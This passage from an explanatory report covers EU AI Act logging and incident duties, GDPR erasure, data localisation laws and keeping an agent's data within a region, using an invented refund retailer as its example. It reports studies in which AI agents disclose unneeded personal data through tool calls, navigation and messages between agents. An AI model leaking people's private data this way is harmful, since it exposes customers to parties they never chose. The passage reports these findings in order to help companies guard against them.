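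The retention rules have gaps too. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page show that providers and deployers need to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the model host has the only full transcript and deletes it after 30 days, the retailer can't rerun the case, even though it may have broken no rule. Six months is also short, because the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, has five years from an infringement to act on it. The retailer's short records take up 110 GB every six months, so keeping them for five years would need about 1.1 TB.

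### Incidents, inspections and fines

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Before it tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

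When an engineer finds a harmful line in a high-risk agent's instructions, the safer order is to stop the agent, save the logs, the instructions and the model version, inform the authorities, and only then correct the line. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 73 has applied since August 2026. The July 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on until December 2027. Preparing for reports now takes little effort, whichever reading turns out to be right.

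Deployers must cooperate with the authorities that supervise their systems. For the retailer, this would be a national authority, because the AI Office mainly handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For those systems, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy and seal records, order access to an AI system and order a company to retain data. It can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information, so submitting a doctored log can lead to a fine even though Article 12 doesn't require technical protection against doctoring.

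According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, fines for breaking operators' duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit for large companies is the higher of the two, which is the 3% once turnover passes €500 million. The limit for small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", is the lower.

### Stricter rules for US brokers

Some financial regulators require protection against tampering. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires brokers and dealers to keep many of their records for three or six years, depending on the type. Before the Commission amended the rule in 2022, firms had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can now instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion and lets them recreate the original record.

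This requirement is much more specific than anything in Article 12, and a hash chain alone doesn't meet it. If someone changes €240 to €190, a hash chain shows that the record has changed but can't recover the €240. A broker could comply using plain write-once storage without any hashes.

The US rule covers only listed types of business record, not everything an agent does. A message from a broker's agent to a client would probably count as a business communication, but a plan the agent drafted and abandoned might not. The EU's AI Act requires banks and other financial firms with internal governance duties under EU law to keep their AI logs as part of the documentation they already keep under financial law, so they may have to keep the logs for longer than six months.

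### Keeping records and erasing personal data

Stronger protection against changes makes it harder to remove a customer's data from a log. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it and gives people a right to have it erased. The right has exceptions, including for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

The AI Act doesn't resolve the conflict. Its six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the July 2026 amendment confirms that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from two narrow exceptions. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That baseline is useful for high-risk systems, but the retailer can't cite it for the ordinary refund agent. The retailer needs other reasons for how long it keeps that agent's logs,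 such as accounting rules or the time customers usually take to complain.

Suppose the customer with the €240 coffee machine asks the retailer on day 60 to erase all their personal data. The retailer still has the full transcript, which mentions the customer's illness, because a clerk approved the refund. It can probably justify keeping the amount, the date and the approval for its accounts, but would struggle to justify keeping the remark about the illness. But if the transcript is inside the hash chain, deleting it breaks the chain, and an auditor can't tell the deletion from a cover-up.

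The simplest remedy is to store the transcript separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The retailer can then delete the transcript, and the chain will still pass every check. The retailer should add a record of who deleted the text, when and why. Names can stay out of the chain in the same way. The log identifies each customer by a random number, a separate table links numbers to names, and the retailer can delete a customer's row from that table.

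Backups make deletion harder because copies of the transcript may be on several machines and at the log-storage company. If the retailer encrypts every transcript before storing it, it can later destroy the key to make all the encrypted copies unreadable at once.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each record's key from a key for its batch, which lets an auditor read selected records but not the others. But destroying a record's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. They therefore advise destroying or re-encrypting the batch key. Even that seems insufficient in their design, since the batch keys are computed from a single master secret. Destroying the master secret would make the entire log unreadable.

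A separate random key for each case would be better for the retailer. At 20,000 cases a day and 32 bytes per key, six months of keys take up about 117 MB. Destroying one key erases that case's transcript and leaves the others readable.

The fingerprint left in the chain can still reveal a short, predictable text, just as a hashed refund amount can reveal the amount. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing, and destroying that number along with the key, prevents this.

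Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and whether someone could link the remaining data to a person. Destroying keys also has no effect on unencrypted copies. The model host and the translation service both received the customer's message in readable form, so the retailer's contracts have to require them to delete it too.

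Anyone who can destroy the decryption keys can also destroy evidence, so a refunds manager with that power could hide a bad decision by deleting its record and calling the deletion a privacy measure. The privacy lead should therefore control the keys and, before destroying one, check that the customer has no open complaint and that no authority has ordered the retailer to keep the data.

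## Tracing where an agent's data goes and which rules apply

Before the retailer can have a customer's message deleted everywhere, it has to know who has a copy and in which country. Knowing this also helps it work out which laws apply. Some laws require data to stay inside a country, some let it leave under certain conditions, and some prohibit access from named countries.

### What each kind of law restricts

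Data localisation laws differ in how much they forbid. Operators of Australia's national health-record system may not take the records abroad, or hold or process them there. If an operator's agent sent a record to a US-hosted model for a summary, the operator would break this rule even if the host kept nothing. India's central bank imposes a narrower duty on payment companies, which must store payment data in India.

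China's Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal information above a set volume, to store it in China and pass a government security assessment before sending any abroad. Other companies can usually sign a standard contract or obtain a certificate instead. Rules from March 2024 exempt most companies that export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. An agent can reach that limit quickly: if the invented retailer entered China and handled 5,000 different Chinese customers a day, it would take 20 days. The 2024 rules also exempt transfers needed for a cross-border purchase, which may cover the refund itself but probably not a foreign company's copy of the log.

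The EU's GDPR has no general requirement to store personal data in the EU, and it allows transfers outside the EU if the exporter meets one of the conditions in Chapter V.

The US Justice Department's bulk data rule restricts who may access bulk sensitive data about Americans. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for university researchers, lists six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule took effect in April 2025, and McDermott's *Navigating DOJ’s Final Rule on Preventing Access to Bulk US Sensitive Data* (2025) gives 8 July 2025 as the end of the grace period for enforcement. The rule binds "U.S. persons", which Borgia and Ariely's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Foreign Access to Americans’ Sensitive Data* (2025) describes as a broad term. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that it also reaches vendors and contractors linked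 to the six countries. The rule prohibits some transactions and allows others only with specified security measures.

Suppose a US shop keeps its customers' payment histories in Ohio and hires a company in Shenzhen to maintain its refund agent. The data never leaves Ohio, but the rule applies once the contractor can see the histories of more than 10,000 Americans. An agent that handles 20,000 cases a day could pass that number in half a day.

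| Law | Storage | Processing and copies abroad | Access from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, national health records | Only in Australia | Banned | Banned |
| China, for large handlers | In China | Only after a security assessment | Counts as an export |
| GDPR | Anywhere, on conditions | On conditions | Counts as a transfer if another organisation gets it |
| US bulk data rule | No duty to store in the US | Depends on who gets the data | Banned or restricted for the six countries and people linked to them |

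### The GDPR does not require storage in Europe

Many people think the GDPR requires companies to keep Europeans' data in Europe. Even Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*, call it a data localisation law and define localisation as storage in the country where the user is. But Chapter V sets conditions for transfers, and an exporter can meet them in three main ways:

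- Under Article 45, the European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately. Its list includes Japan, the UK and Switzerland, but not India.
- Under Article 46, the exporter can provide safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission has approved.
- Article 49 contains narrow exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent.

Using a server in India can therefore be lawful, while data kept in Frankfurt can still be transferred unlawfully if a foreign supplier has access to it. According to the EDPB, this applies even if support staff only view the data on a screen. Wyrick's *Everything Is Somewhat Illuminated* explains that an employee of the retailer who opens the log on a trip to India makes no transfer, because the employee is part of the same organisation. Access by a separate company in the same corporate group could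 still involve a transfer.

A customer who types an address into a foreign shop's website doesn't make a transfer either. The EDPB warns that a company collecting data this way must still address the risks of processing it abroad under the GDPR's general rules, including those on security. Italy's data protection authority used those rules against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in January 2025. Bronsky, Brisov and colleagues report in *EU Trends and Developments* (2026) that the authority treated storage in China as a breach of the security rules and restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data two days after first questioning the company.

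An exporter that can't meet any of the conditions can't transfer the data. This nearly happened with transfers to the United States in 2020, when US surveillance law led the EU's highest court to strike down an arrangement for sending data to US companies. Its replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, covers US companies that agree to specified privacy commitments. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*).

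Critics challenged the framework again in 2026, after the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, from noyb, the campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework, may no longer be independent. Schrems announced a lawsuit in July (Rath, 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*). In November, EU and US officials said the ruling did not threaten the framework (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Those officials run the framework, so their confidence is weak evidence of how a court would rule.

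The retailer can rely on the framework for now and sign standard clauses with the model host as a fallback. But the clauses require the retailer to check that the data keeps essentially equivalent protection in the US, so a court ruling against the framework could weaken them too.

### Why an agent has no single location

A company can usually list the main site and backups of a database it runs. But an agent's data moves each time the agent looks something up, calls the model or a tool, saves a memory or hands over a case, and again when someone logs the run or a supplier helps fix a problem. *When AI Agents Travel* (Chizhik, 2026), a trade magazine article, calls each movement a hop and argues that companies should check hops instead of server locations.

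*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) observes that an agent's harness often runs locally while its model runs remotely. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial deployment in which an agent replaced a conventional rules engine. Customers' financial data then passed through a document store and a model service, two exit points that the old system didn't have.

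Some data transfers are hard to find in a tool's code. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code may contain no outgoing connection, because the harness forwards the tool's results to the remote model. At 50 KB of input per action, the invented retailer's agents send about 15 GB a day to the US host, which may receive the same customer message up to 15 times in one case.

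Some of the data doesn't exist until the agent runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a conclusion about an identifiable person is personal data even though the person never supplied it. The fraud agent's result is an example, and it won't appear in an inventory of the data the retailer collected.

The route can also depend on the case. If a customer attaches a photo of the broken kettle, the agent may need a model that can read images. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a Canadian compliance system whose main provider's image service didn't meet Canada's residency requirements, so the developers sent images to another model inside the country. Someone who had checked only the text model would have missed this hop.

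### Two refunds, hop by hop

Suppose the retailer is a German company with one customer database in Frankfurt. A customer in Germany and a customer in India each ask for a refund, one in German and the other in English. The GDPR covers both requests, because it applies to a company established in the EU wherever its customers live. The table lists the GDPR basis for each hop.

| Hop | Data sent | Recipient | Subprocessor | German refund | Indian refund |
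|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Name, order, past refunds | Retailer, Germany | Cloud company, Germany | No transfer | No transfer |
| Translation | Customer's message, agent's reply | Translation service, Ireland | Model operator, Singapore | Standard clauses for Singapore | No hop |
| Inference | Message and every tool result | Model host, US | Data-centre company, US | Data Privacy Framework if the host has joined, otherwise standard clauses | Same |
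| Hand-off | Case, payment details, fraud result | Retailer's fraud agent, Germany | Model host, US | Same as inference | Same as inference |
| Memory | Note for the customer's next contact | Model host, US | Data-centre company, US | Same as inference | Same as inference |
| Payment | Name, amount, payment reference | Payment service, Germany | Partner in India, for the Indian refund only | No transfer | Standard clauses |
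| Logging | All recorded actions | Log-storage company, Germany | None | No transfer | No transfer |
| Support | Any log entry on the screen | Log-storage company, Germany | Support contractor, India | Standard clauses | Standard clauses |
| Reply | Outcome of the case | Customer | None | No transfer | No transfer |

Indian law adds few requirements for the second refund, because India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers unless the government restricts the destination. However, the payment partner also has to follow the payment-data rule. Oddly, the retailer needs standard clauses before a contractor in India may look at an Indian customer's data (last column).

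Each refund's data crosses the EU's border five times. If the retailer moved the model to Frankfurt, a check of the model's region would pass, but the data would still cross the border twice. The German customer's message would still go to Singapore and the Indian customer's payment details to India, and the support contractor could still read both cases.

The subprocessor column is the hardest to fill in. The translation service's address is in Ireland, and only its contract or its list of subprocessors shows that the text goes to Singapore. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that several AI providers cite particular GDPR articles in their privacy policies, which helps identify the legal basis. But a policy describes the provider's general practice, and the retailer's contract may differ. Chizhik suggests recording three real runs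 and labelling every hop with its region and type of data. No test results support this advice, but the exercise takes little effort, and it would reveal the Singapore hop if someone asked the translation service where its model runs.

### What agents and tools send to others

Researchers have measured several of these hops, often with models that are now old. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests that contained personal details. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included sensitive information that the tool didn't need. In one case, a weather service received a clinic's address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", though it needed only the city. Explicit privacy instructions cut the share to 36% for one model but only to 76% for another.

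Every request contained something the model could overshare, so ordinary refunds would probably produce lower figures. Still, a refund agent could put a remark about a customer's illness into the free-text field of a payment request. Li and Xu built a filter that rewrites tool calls before they are sent. It cut exposure by 81% to 92% on their own privacy score and added a median delay of under two milliseconds. But its basic version caught fewer than half of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, so it can't replace checking where the data goes.

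Agents that browse the web also disclose information through what they click. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay with shopping requests that mixed relevant and irrelevant personal details. The agents disclosed irrelevant details about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through typed text. Removing those details beforehand helped the agents complete up to 17.9% more tasks. A log that recorded only typed text would miss most of these disclosures.

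Hand-offs between agents carry more private data than final replies do. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) analysed 4,979 runs in which agents had access to private data, some of which their tasks didn't require. That unneeded data leaked into messages between agents at a rate of 68.8%, into shared memory at 46.7% and into final outputs at 27.2%. The standard is strict because it counts sharing between two agents of the same company as a leak. Such sharing matters most when the agents run on models hosted in different countries.

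Tools often pass data on as well. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 remote servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found that 81 connected to another outside service. The team could test only a small part of the servers it found, so the share may differ among other servers. The retailer's gateway would record the call to the first server but not that server's connection to the outside service.

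Yan and colleagues scanned the code of 10,655 tool servers and found a risk of privacy leaks in 1,317, or 12.4%. Most of those 1,317 wrote passwords, keys or personal details into their own logs in plain text. But the two rules that looked for sensitive data flowing to an outside destination matched at most 53 servers, about 0.5% of those scanned.

A server's address may not show where data ends up. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found 65 of 76 reachable tool servers on Cloudflare's network, although most of the sample came from a single hosting platform. Cloudflare uses the same addresses in data centres around the world, so an address on its network doesn't identify a country. Links can also obscure where data goes. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, found signs of advertising on only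 0.57% of 101,363 open tool servers, but 64.9% of the advertising links they collected hid their destinations. An agent can't identify which company it will contact before following such a link.

The customer's data also passes through the chat page, which the agent's log doesn't cover. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and captured the web traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and three sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that replays what visitors do on a page. If the retailer's web team added a similar script to the refund chat, it could send the customer's words to an outside company before the agent received them.

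These studies mostly count who receives data rather than which countries it reaches. The best measurement by country covers ordinary websites. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues loaded popular sites from more than 1,000 networks in 19 EU countries in 2022. They located the servers partly by timing responses, since a signal that returns quickly can't have travelled far. On average, 2.3% of the servers were in countries without an adequacy decision. This is hard to repeat for agents because their tool calls start inside a company's systems and outsiders never see them, so the retailer has to measure where its own agent sends data.

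### The case for and against localisation

Governments restrict data flows for different reasons. Chapter V's stated purpose is to protect the privacy of data after it leaves Europe. The US Department of Justice justifies its rule on national security grounds, saying that hostile countries could "weaponize" Americans' data. India's payment-data rule is meant to give supervisors access to records. Industrial policy also plays a part. Bronsky and colleagues report that efforts to localise AI now shape infrastructure and industrial policy across the EU, and that a company's choice of cloud or model may decide whether it can sell to public bodies.

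The DeepSeek case shows that regulators can use location to act quickly against a company with no office in their country. Whether the rules change ordinary behaviour is less clear. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suggest that companies already put servers near their users and so comply by default, which means the law may have little to do with the low figure of 2.3%.

Cost is the most common objection to data restrictions. ITIF estimated in 2021 that a one-point rise on its index of data restrictions cuts a country's trade output by 7% and raises prices in affected industries by 1.5% over five years. ITIF campaigns against such restrictions, and countries that restrict data differ in other ways that affect trade, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Restrictions can also limit which models developers can use. The Canadian developers had to use one that was weaker at general reasoning,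 though good enough for extracting information from charts.

Fragmentation is a practical problem for any company selling in several countries. ITIF counted 144 localisation measures in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. If the invented retailer had to keep German and Indian records apart, its fraud agent couldn't compare them. Someone who made three claims of €190 through a German account and two through an Indian one, with the same payment details, would look to the agent like two unremarkable customers.

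Critics also argue that localisation weakens security, because a company has to protect more sites and may have to use less capable local suppliers. There is less evidence for this than for the cost, and localisation could instead improve security, since local hosting might reduce the dependence on one network that Sohail found. Yan and colleagues' results support a narrower criticism. Most of the risky tool servers exposed secrets in their own logs, and moving such a server to Frankfurt would not make the secrets harder to read.

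## Keeping the data in its region while the agent runs

Suppose the invented retailer decides to keep personal data from German refunds inside the EU. The GDPR doesn't require this, but the retailer would no longer depend on a framework for US transfers that a court might strike down. To do this, it needs software that checks each model request and tool call, and suppliers that promise to keep the data in the EU when they handle those requests and calls.

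### Labelling the data

Each piece of data first needs a label that gives its type and the regions where it may go. A customer's address might be "personal, EU only" and a product description "public, anywhere". Later controls enforce these limits by using the label to decide whether a request may leave the region. Chizhik recommends fixing the labels and the permitted tools before the first model call, so the agent never receives a tool it isn't allowed to use with that data.

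Text is harder to label than database fields, because a customer may mention an illness while complaining about a kettle. A summary that the model writes from several sources has no label either, so a cautious rule gives each output the strictest label among its inputs. Because the harness sends the whole case history with every request, this rule makes everything the model writes after the customer lookup "EU only", even a search for a kettle's model number. The retailer must then either block harmless searches or write a program that confirms a search contains only a model number.

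### Choosing where the model runs

Suppliers make separate commitments about where they store data and where they run the model. If the retailer stores its transcripts in Frankfurt but the model runs in Virginia, the customer's message still goes to Virginia at every step. The difference is clear in suppliers' documents, including OpenAI's page on data controls, Anthropic's *Data residency*, AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* and Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*. *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) describes Microsoft's commitment to Copilot customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland.

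| Service | Where it stores data | Where it runs inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Customer's choice of ten regions | In the chosen region only for the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates |
| Anthropic's API | US | US, or anywhere |
| Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models | Region where the request starts | One region, a wider area such as the EU, or worldwide |
| Google Cloud's agent platform | Location the customer chooses | A country or wider area, depending on the model, or worldwide |
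| Microsoft Copilot, for European customers | EU and EFTA | EU and EFTA, with exceptions |

A company that chooses India in OpenAI's settings gets storage in India, but OpenAI may run the model in another country and temporarily store content there. A German company that needs Claude to run in the EU can't use Anthropic's own API, so it would have to buy access through a cloud company such as AWS.

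A service with a European endpoint may still process data outside Europe. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry service offered Claude in July through an endpoint in Sweden, but inference could run anywhere. One practitioner reported that a big Dutch bank had refused to allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. A customer in HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) anticipated the problem and required AWS to process requests in London, not just accept them there. The engineers went back to an older connection method after running into a limitation with the newest one.

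Regional inference usually costs about 10% more. OpenAI adds 10% for eligible models released since 5 March 2026, and Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard price for US-only inference. AWS says worldwide routing saves about 10%. If the invented retailer spends €5,000 a day on inference, a 10% surcharge adds €182,500 a year, or 2.5 cents per refund.

### Exceptions in the small print

Some suppliers move inference to other regions when they are busy. Microsoft may run European customers' Copilot requests in the United States, Canada or Australia at times of peak demand, so a test when demand is low would probably not detect it. This "flex routing" is on by default for eligible organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, though an administrator can turn it off.

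The retailer's backup plan can also send data out of the region if it routes requests to a global endpoint whenever the Frankfurt model fails. Chizhik advises queueing the work or handing it to people instead. An hour's outage would delay about 833 refunds, which seems acceptable if it keeps the data in the region as promised.

Suppliers also log copies of requests to look for abuse. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Customers who choose a region outside the US need OpenAI's approval for settings that generally exclude their content from the logs. OpenAI can withdraw these settings from particular customers, and it keeps suspected child abuse images regardless of the settings. On the cheaper ChatGPT Business plan, choosing a region covers storage but not inference, and safety data stays in the US, according to OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*.

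AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose inputs and outputs AWS keeps. AWS stores this data in the region that ran the inference, even if the request came from elsewhere. For Anthropic's Claude Fable models, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days unless the customer qualifies for an exemption.

These terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days and have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS does any human review itself and doesn't share the content with the model's provider. A retailer that recorded its data flows in June and hasn't checked since would wrongly list Anthropic as the recipient.

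Bedrock's retention setting also applies to one region at a time. If the retailer forbids retention in Frankfurt and later adds a second region for extra capacity, the new region follows each model's default until someone changes the setting there.

OpenAI's data residency commitment has other gaps that particularly affect agents. The list of eligible services doesn't include its agents endpoint, which stores an agent's state until the customer deletes it. The commitment also excludes "system data", such as usage statistics, support requests and the template that specifies the structure of a model's output. If an engineer pastes a real customer's case into that template as an example, the commitment doesn't cover that copy of the data.

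Data can also leave the region through web search or the choice of model. OpenAI leaves external search available in ChatGPT unless an administrator disables it, even for customers who pay for inference in the United Arab Emirates. Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions* states that an EU administrator who turns on the Gemini 3.6 Flash model must accept a warning that Google will route the model's traffic to the global region.

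### Claude in Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's commitment to store and process data in Europe, but a product inside the boundary can include a model from a supplier outside it. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to its list of continuing transfers out of the boundary. It also left them off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, so an administrator had to turn them on.

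On 5 November, Lamanna announced that Microsoft would move processing of Claude requests from Copilot into the EU Data Boundary by the end of 2026. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that the move starts in December. On 9 December, Microsoft will also turn Claude on for EU and EFTA organisations that have never changed the setting.

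Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that UK organisations get the same new default on the same day, but that Anthropic will process their data in the US. The UK is outside the boundary, so an international company could have Claude running in Europe for its Dublin office and in the US for its London office without anyone at the company having chosen either arrangement.

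The December change also leaves out Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have a separate setting that is off by default everywhere. Anthropic itself stores the data from these models, outside the terms of Microsoft's customer agreement, so an administrator who approves "Claude in Copilot" needs to know which models that includes.

If the retailer's staff used Copilot to draft replies to customers, this new default would add a supplier without triggering the "new tool or supplier" row in its matrix. The security lead should therefore review suppliers' announced changes monthly and confirm that the processing has moved before anyone relies on the boundary.

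### Allowing only listed destinations

A gateway can enforce a list of approved destinations, each with the data labels it may receive. If the agent tries to follow a link to an unlisted destination or use a tool that nobody has reviewed, the gateway blocks the request. Someone has to maintain the list, and the agent will fail at some tasks it could otherwise have completed.

A list of allowed regions can also be too strict. If a company's AWS policy allows only Frankfurt but its model requests use EU-wide routing, the requests fail whenever AWS tries to send them to another EU region. The company has to allow every region on the route. AWS never changes the list of regions for an existing EU route, so the company needs to review it only once, but worldwide routes grow as AWS adds regions.

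The list also can't control what an approved recipient does with the data. Suppose the invented retailer moves inference to Frankfurt and adds its Irish translation service to the list. When the model requests a translation of the message about the cracked kettle, the gateway allows the request, and the service sends the text to its model operator in Singapore.

| Log field | Model request | Translation request |
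|---|---|---|
| Data label | Personal, EU only | Personal, EU only |
| Supplier's address | Germany | Ireland |
| Gateway decision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Processing region | Germany | Singapore |

Only the processing region on the translation request shows the failure. A log with one region for the whole case would probably show Germany, because the model runs there. If the retailer filled in the translation request's region from the supplier's address, the log would show Ireland. The retailer needs to get the actual region from the service's list of subprocessors or, better, from the service's response. Anthropic's API returns a field that shows where inference ran, and the retailer could ask its translation service for the same.

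With the right values in the log, one search for "EU only" data processed outside the EU finds the problem. If half of the retailer's 20,000 daily cases are in German and each of those needs two translations, the search returns 20,000 requests on the first day.

The suppliers don't claim to prevent this transfer. Anthropic warns that its US-only inference setting doesn't affect where connected services such as Slack process data, and OpenAI excludes outside tool servers from its data residency commitment. The retailer's simplest remedy is to have the Frankfurt model do the translation, which removes the transfer and one supplier.

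### Removing or replacing personal details

If the retailer has to keep the foreign translator, it can at least send it less personal data. Before the message leaves, a program in Frankfurt replaces the customer's name with "CUSTOMER_1" and the order number with "ORDER_1". The program keeps a table of the replacements and restores the originals when the translation returns. An auditor can use the same table to reconstruct what the customer wrote.

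This works well for details with a predictable format. But a message such as "I bought it for the hospice in our village, where I'm the only night nurse" could identify someone without a name or number. The filter will also miss some names. If the retailer sends 10,000 German messages a day with one name in each, and the filter catches 99% of the names, 100 names a day still reach Singapore. Under the GDPR, the messages remain personal data for the retailer as long as it can reverse the replacements, so the retailer should keep its standard contractual clauses with the translator.

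Replacing data with placeholders can also prevent the agent from doing its job. The fraud agent needs to know whether two claims used the same card, so the program has to give a card the same placeholder every time. Anyone who receives the data can then link that customer's claims, even without knowing the card number.

### Keeping memory and logs in the region

An agent's memory can remain abroad after its other parts have moved to the required region. With Anthropic's managed agents, a company can run the tools and store their files on its own machines. But Anthropic's *Data residency* states that Anthropic still stores the contents of the agent's memory, and the US is the only storage location it offers. The invented retailer could instead keep the agent's notes in its Frankfurt database and add the relevant note to each request. This takes some engineering work, but the retailer can then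 delete a customer's note without asking a supplier.

Logging and testing tools need the same check. Tracing for OpenAI's realtime service, which handles live speech, doesn't yet comply with the company's EU residency commitment. A telephone refund agent could therefore keep the call in Europe but send its trace elsewhere. According to AWS's *Cross region inference*, the company's built-in tool for evaluating agents may process prompts and outputs outside the home region, though within the same geography. Customers who can't accept this can build their own evaluators.

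Asking the model host to retain no transcripts is good for privacy, but it leaves an auditor without a second copy to compare with the retailer's log. The retailer should keep the full transcript itself before it turns on zero retention.

### Keys that the customer holds

Some suppliers let customers hold the encryption keys for stored data. OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, for example, encrypts content with a key from the customer's own key service. If the customer withdraws the key, nobody can read the stored content, even someone who has stolen a copy of the disks.

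A customer-held key doesn't protect data during inference, because an ordinary model has to work on readable text. OpenAI supports only the key services of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, so customers who use another service have to copy their keys to one of these three. A German company that chose a German key service to keep its keys away from US companies would have to give one of them a copy. Some OpenAI features don't work with customer-held keys, and if the key service fails, the agent may lose access to its stored data.

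### Hardware proof

A customer usually can't check a supplier's promise about region from outside. Specialised chips offer partial proof through a method called remote attestation:

1. The chip runs the model in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't ordinarily read.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the software in that area.
3. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
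4. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. It sends data only if both are right.

This can stop a supplier from quietly replacing the approved software with a version that copies prompts. But it proves only which software is running, not where, since the same chip would produce the same result in Frankfurt or Virginia.

Timing can narrow down the chip's location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip between Frankfurt and Virginia, about 6,500 km apart, takes at least 65 milliseconds. If the chip signs a random number sent from Frankfurt and returns it within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 km of Frankfurt. That rules out Virginia but not London, which is outside the EU and only about 640 km away. The retailer has to time this exchange separately from the model's answers,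 because the time a model takes to answer would hide the signal's travel time.

The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several protected designs. The supplier has to offer suitable hardware for the chosen model and publish enough about its software for the customer to recognise the fingerprint. This is probably too much trouble for kettle refunds but may be worthwhile for medical records.

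### Why location does not settle control

Even if all the hardware is in Frankfurt, the company that operates it may have to obey a foreign government. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or other legal order can require communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. InfoQ notes that the Act applies to Anthropic as a US company. European law may forbid the same disclosure, because Article 48 of the GDPR doesn't recognise a foreign order unless an international agreement supports it.

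US authorities still need a legal order for particular data, and they are unlikely to want routine records such as reports of cracked kettles. A European ministry or a law firm has more reason to worry. Their main concern is whether the supplier can read the data, because a supplier without the key can hand over only encrypted text.

A more ordinary way for data to leave its region is through staff who access it from elsewhere. Microsoft acknowledges that personnel outside the EU Data Boundary may remotely access data stored inside it. The hypothetical log-storage company's support contractor in India has the same kind of access.

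"Sovereign cloud" services, sold to customers who want to limit foreign control, vary a lot. Microsoft offers more processing within individual countries and a version of its cloud software that can run disconnected on the customer's premises. The operator still has the same owner when processing stays in the country. Disconnected operation limits foreign control further, because Microsoft has no live connection through which to fetch the data.

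Keeping the data in its region leaves a company with fewer services to choose from. Earlier in 2026, Microsoft didn't offer Anthropic's models in its sovereign clouds. A company can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so it doesn't need an outside model host. It then has to maintain the machines itself, and it can't use models whose developers keep the weights private.

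### The TikTok decision

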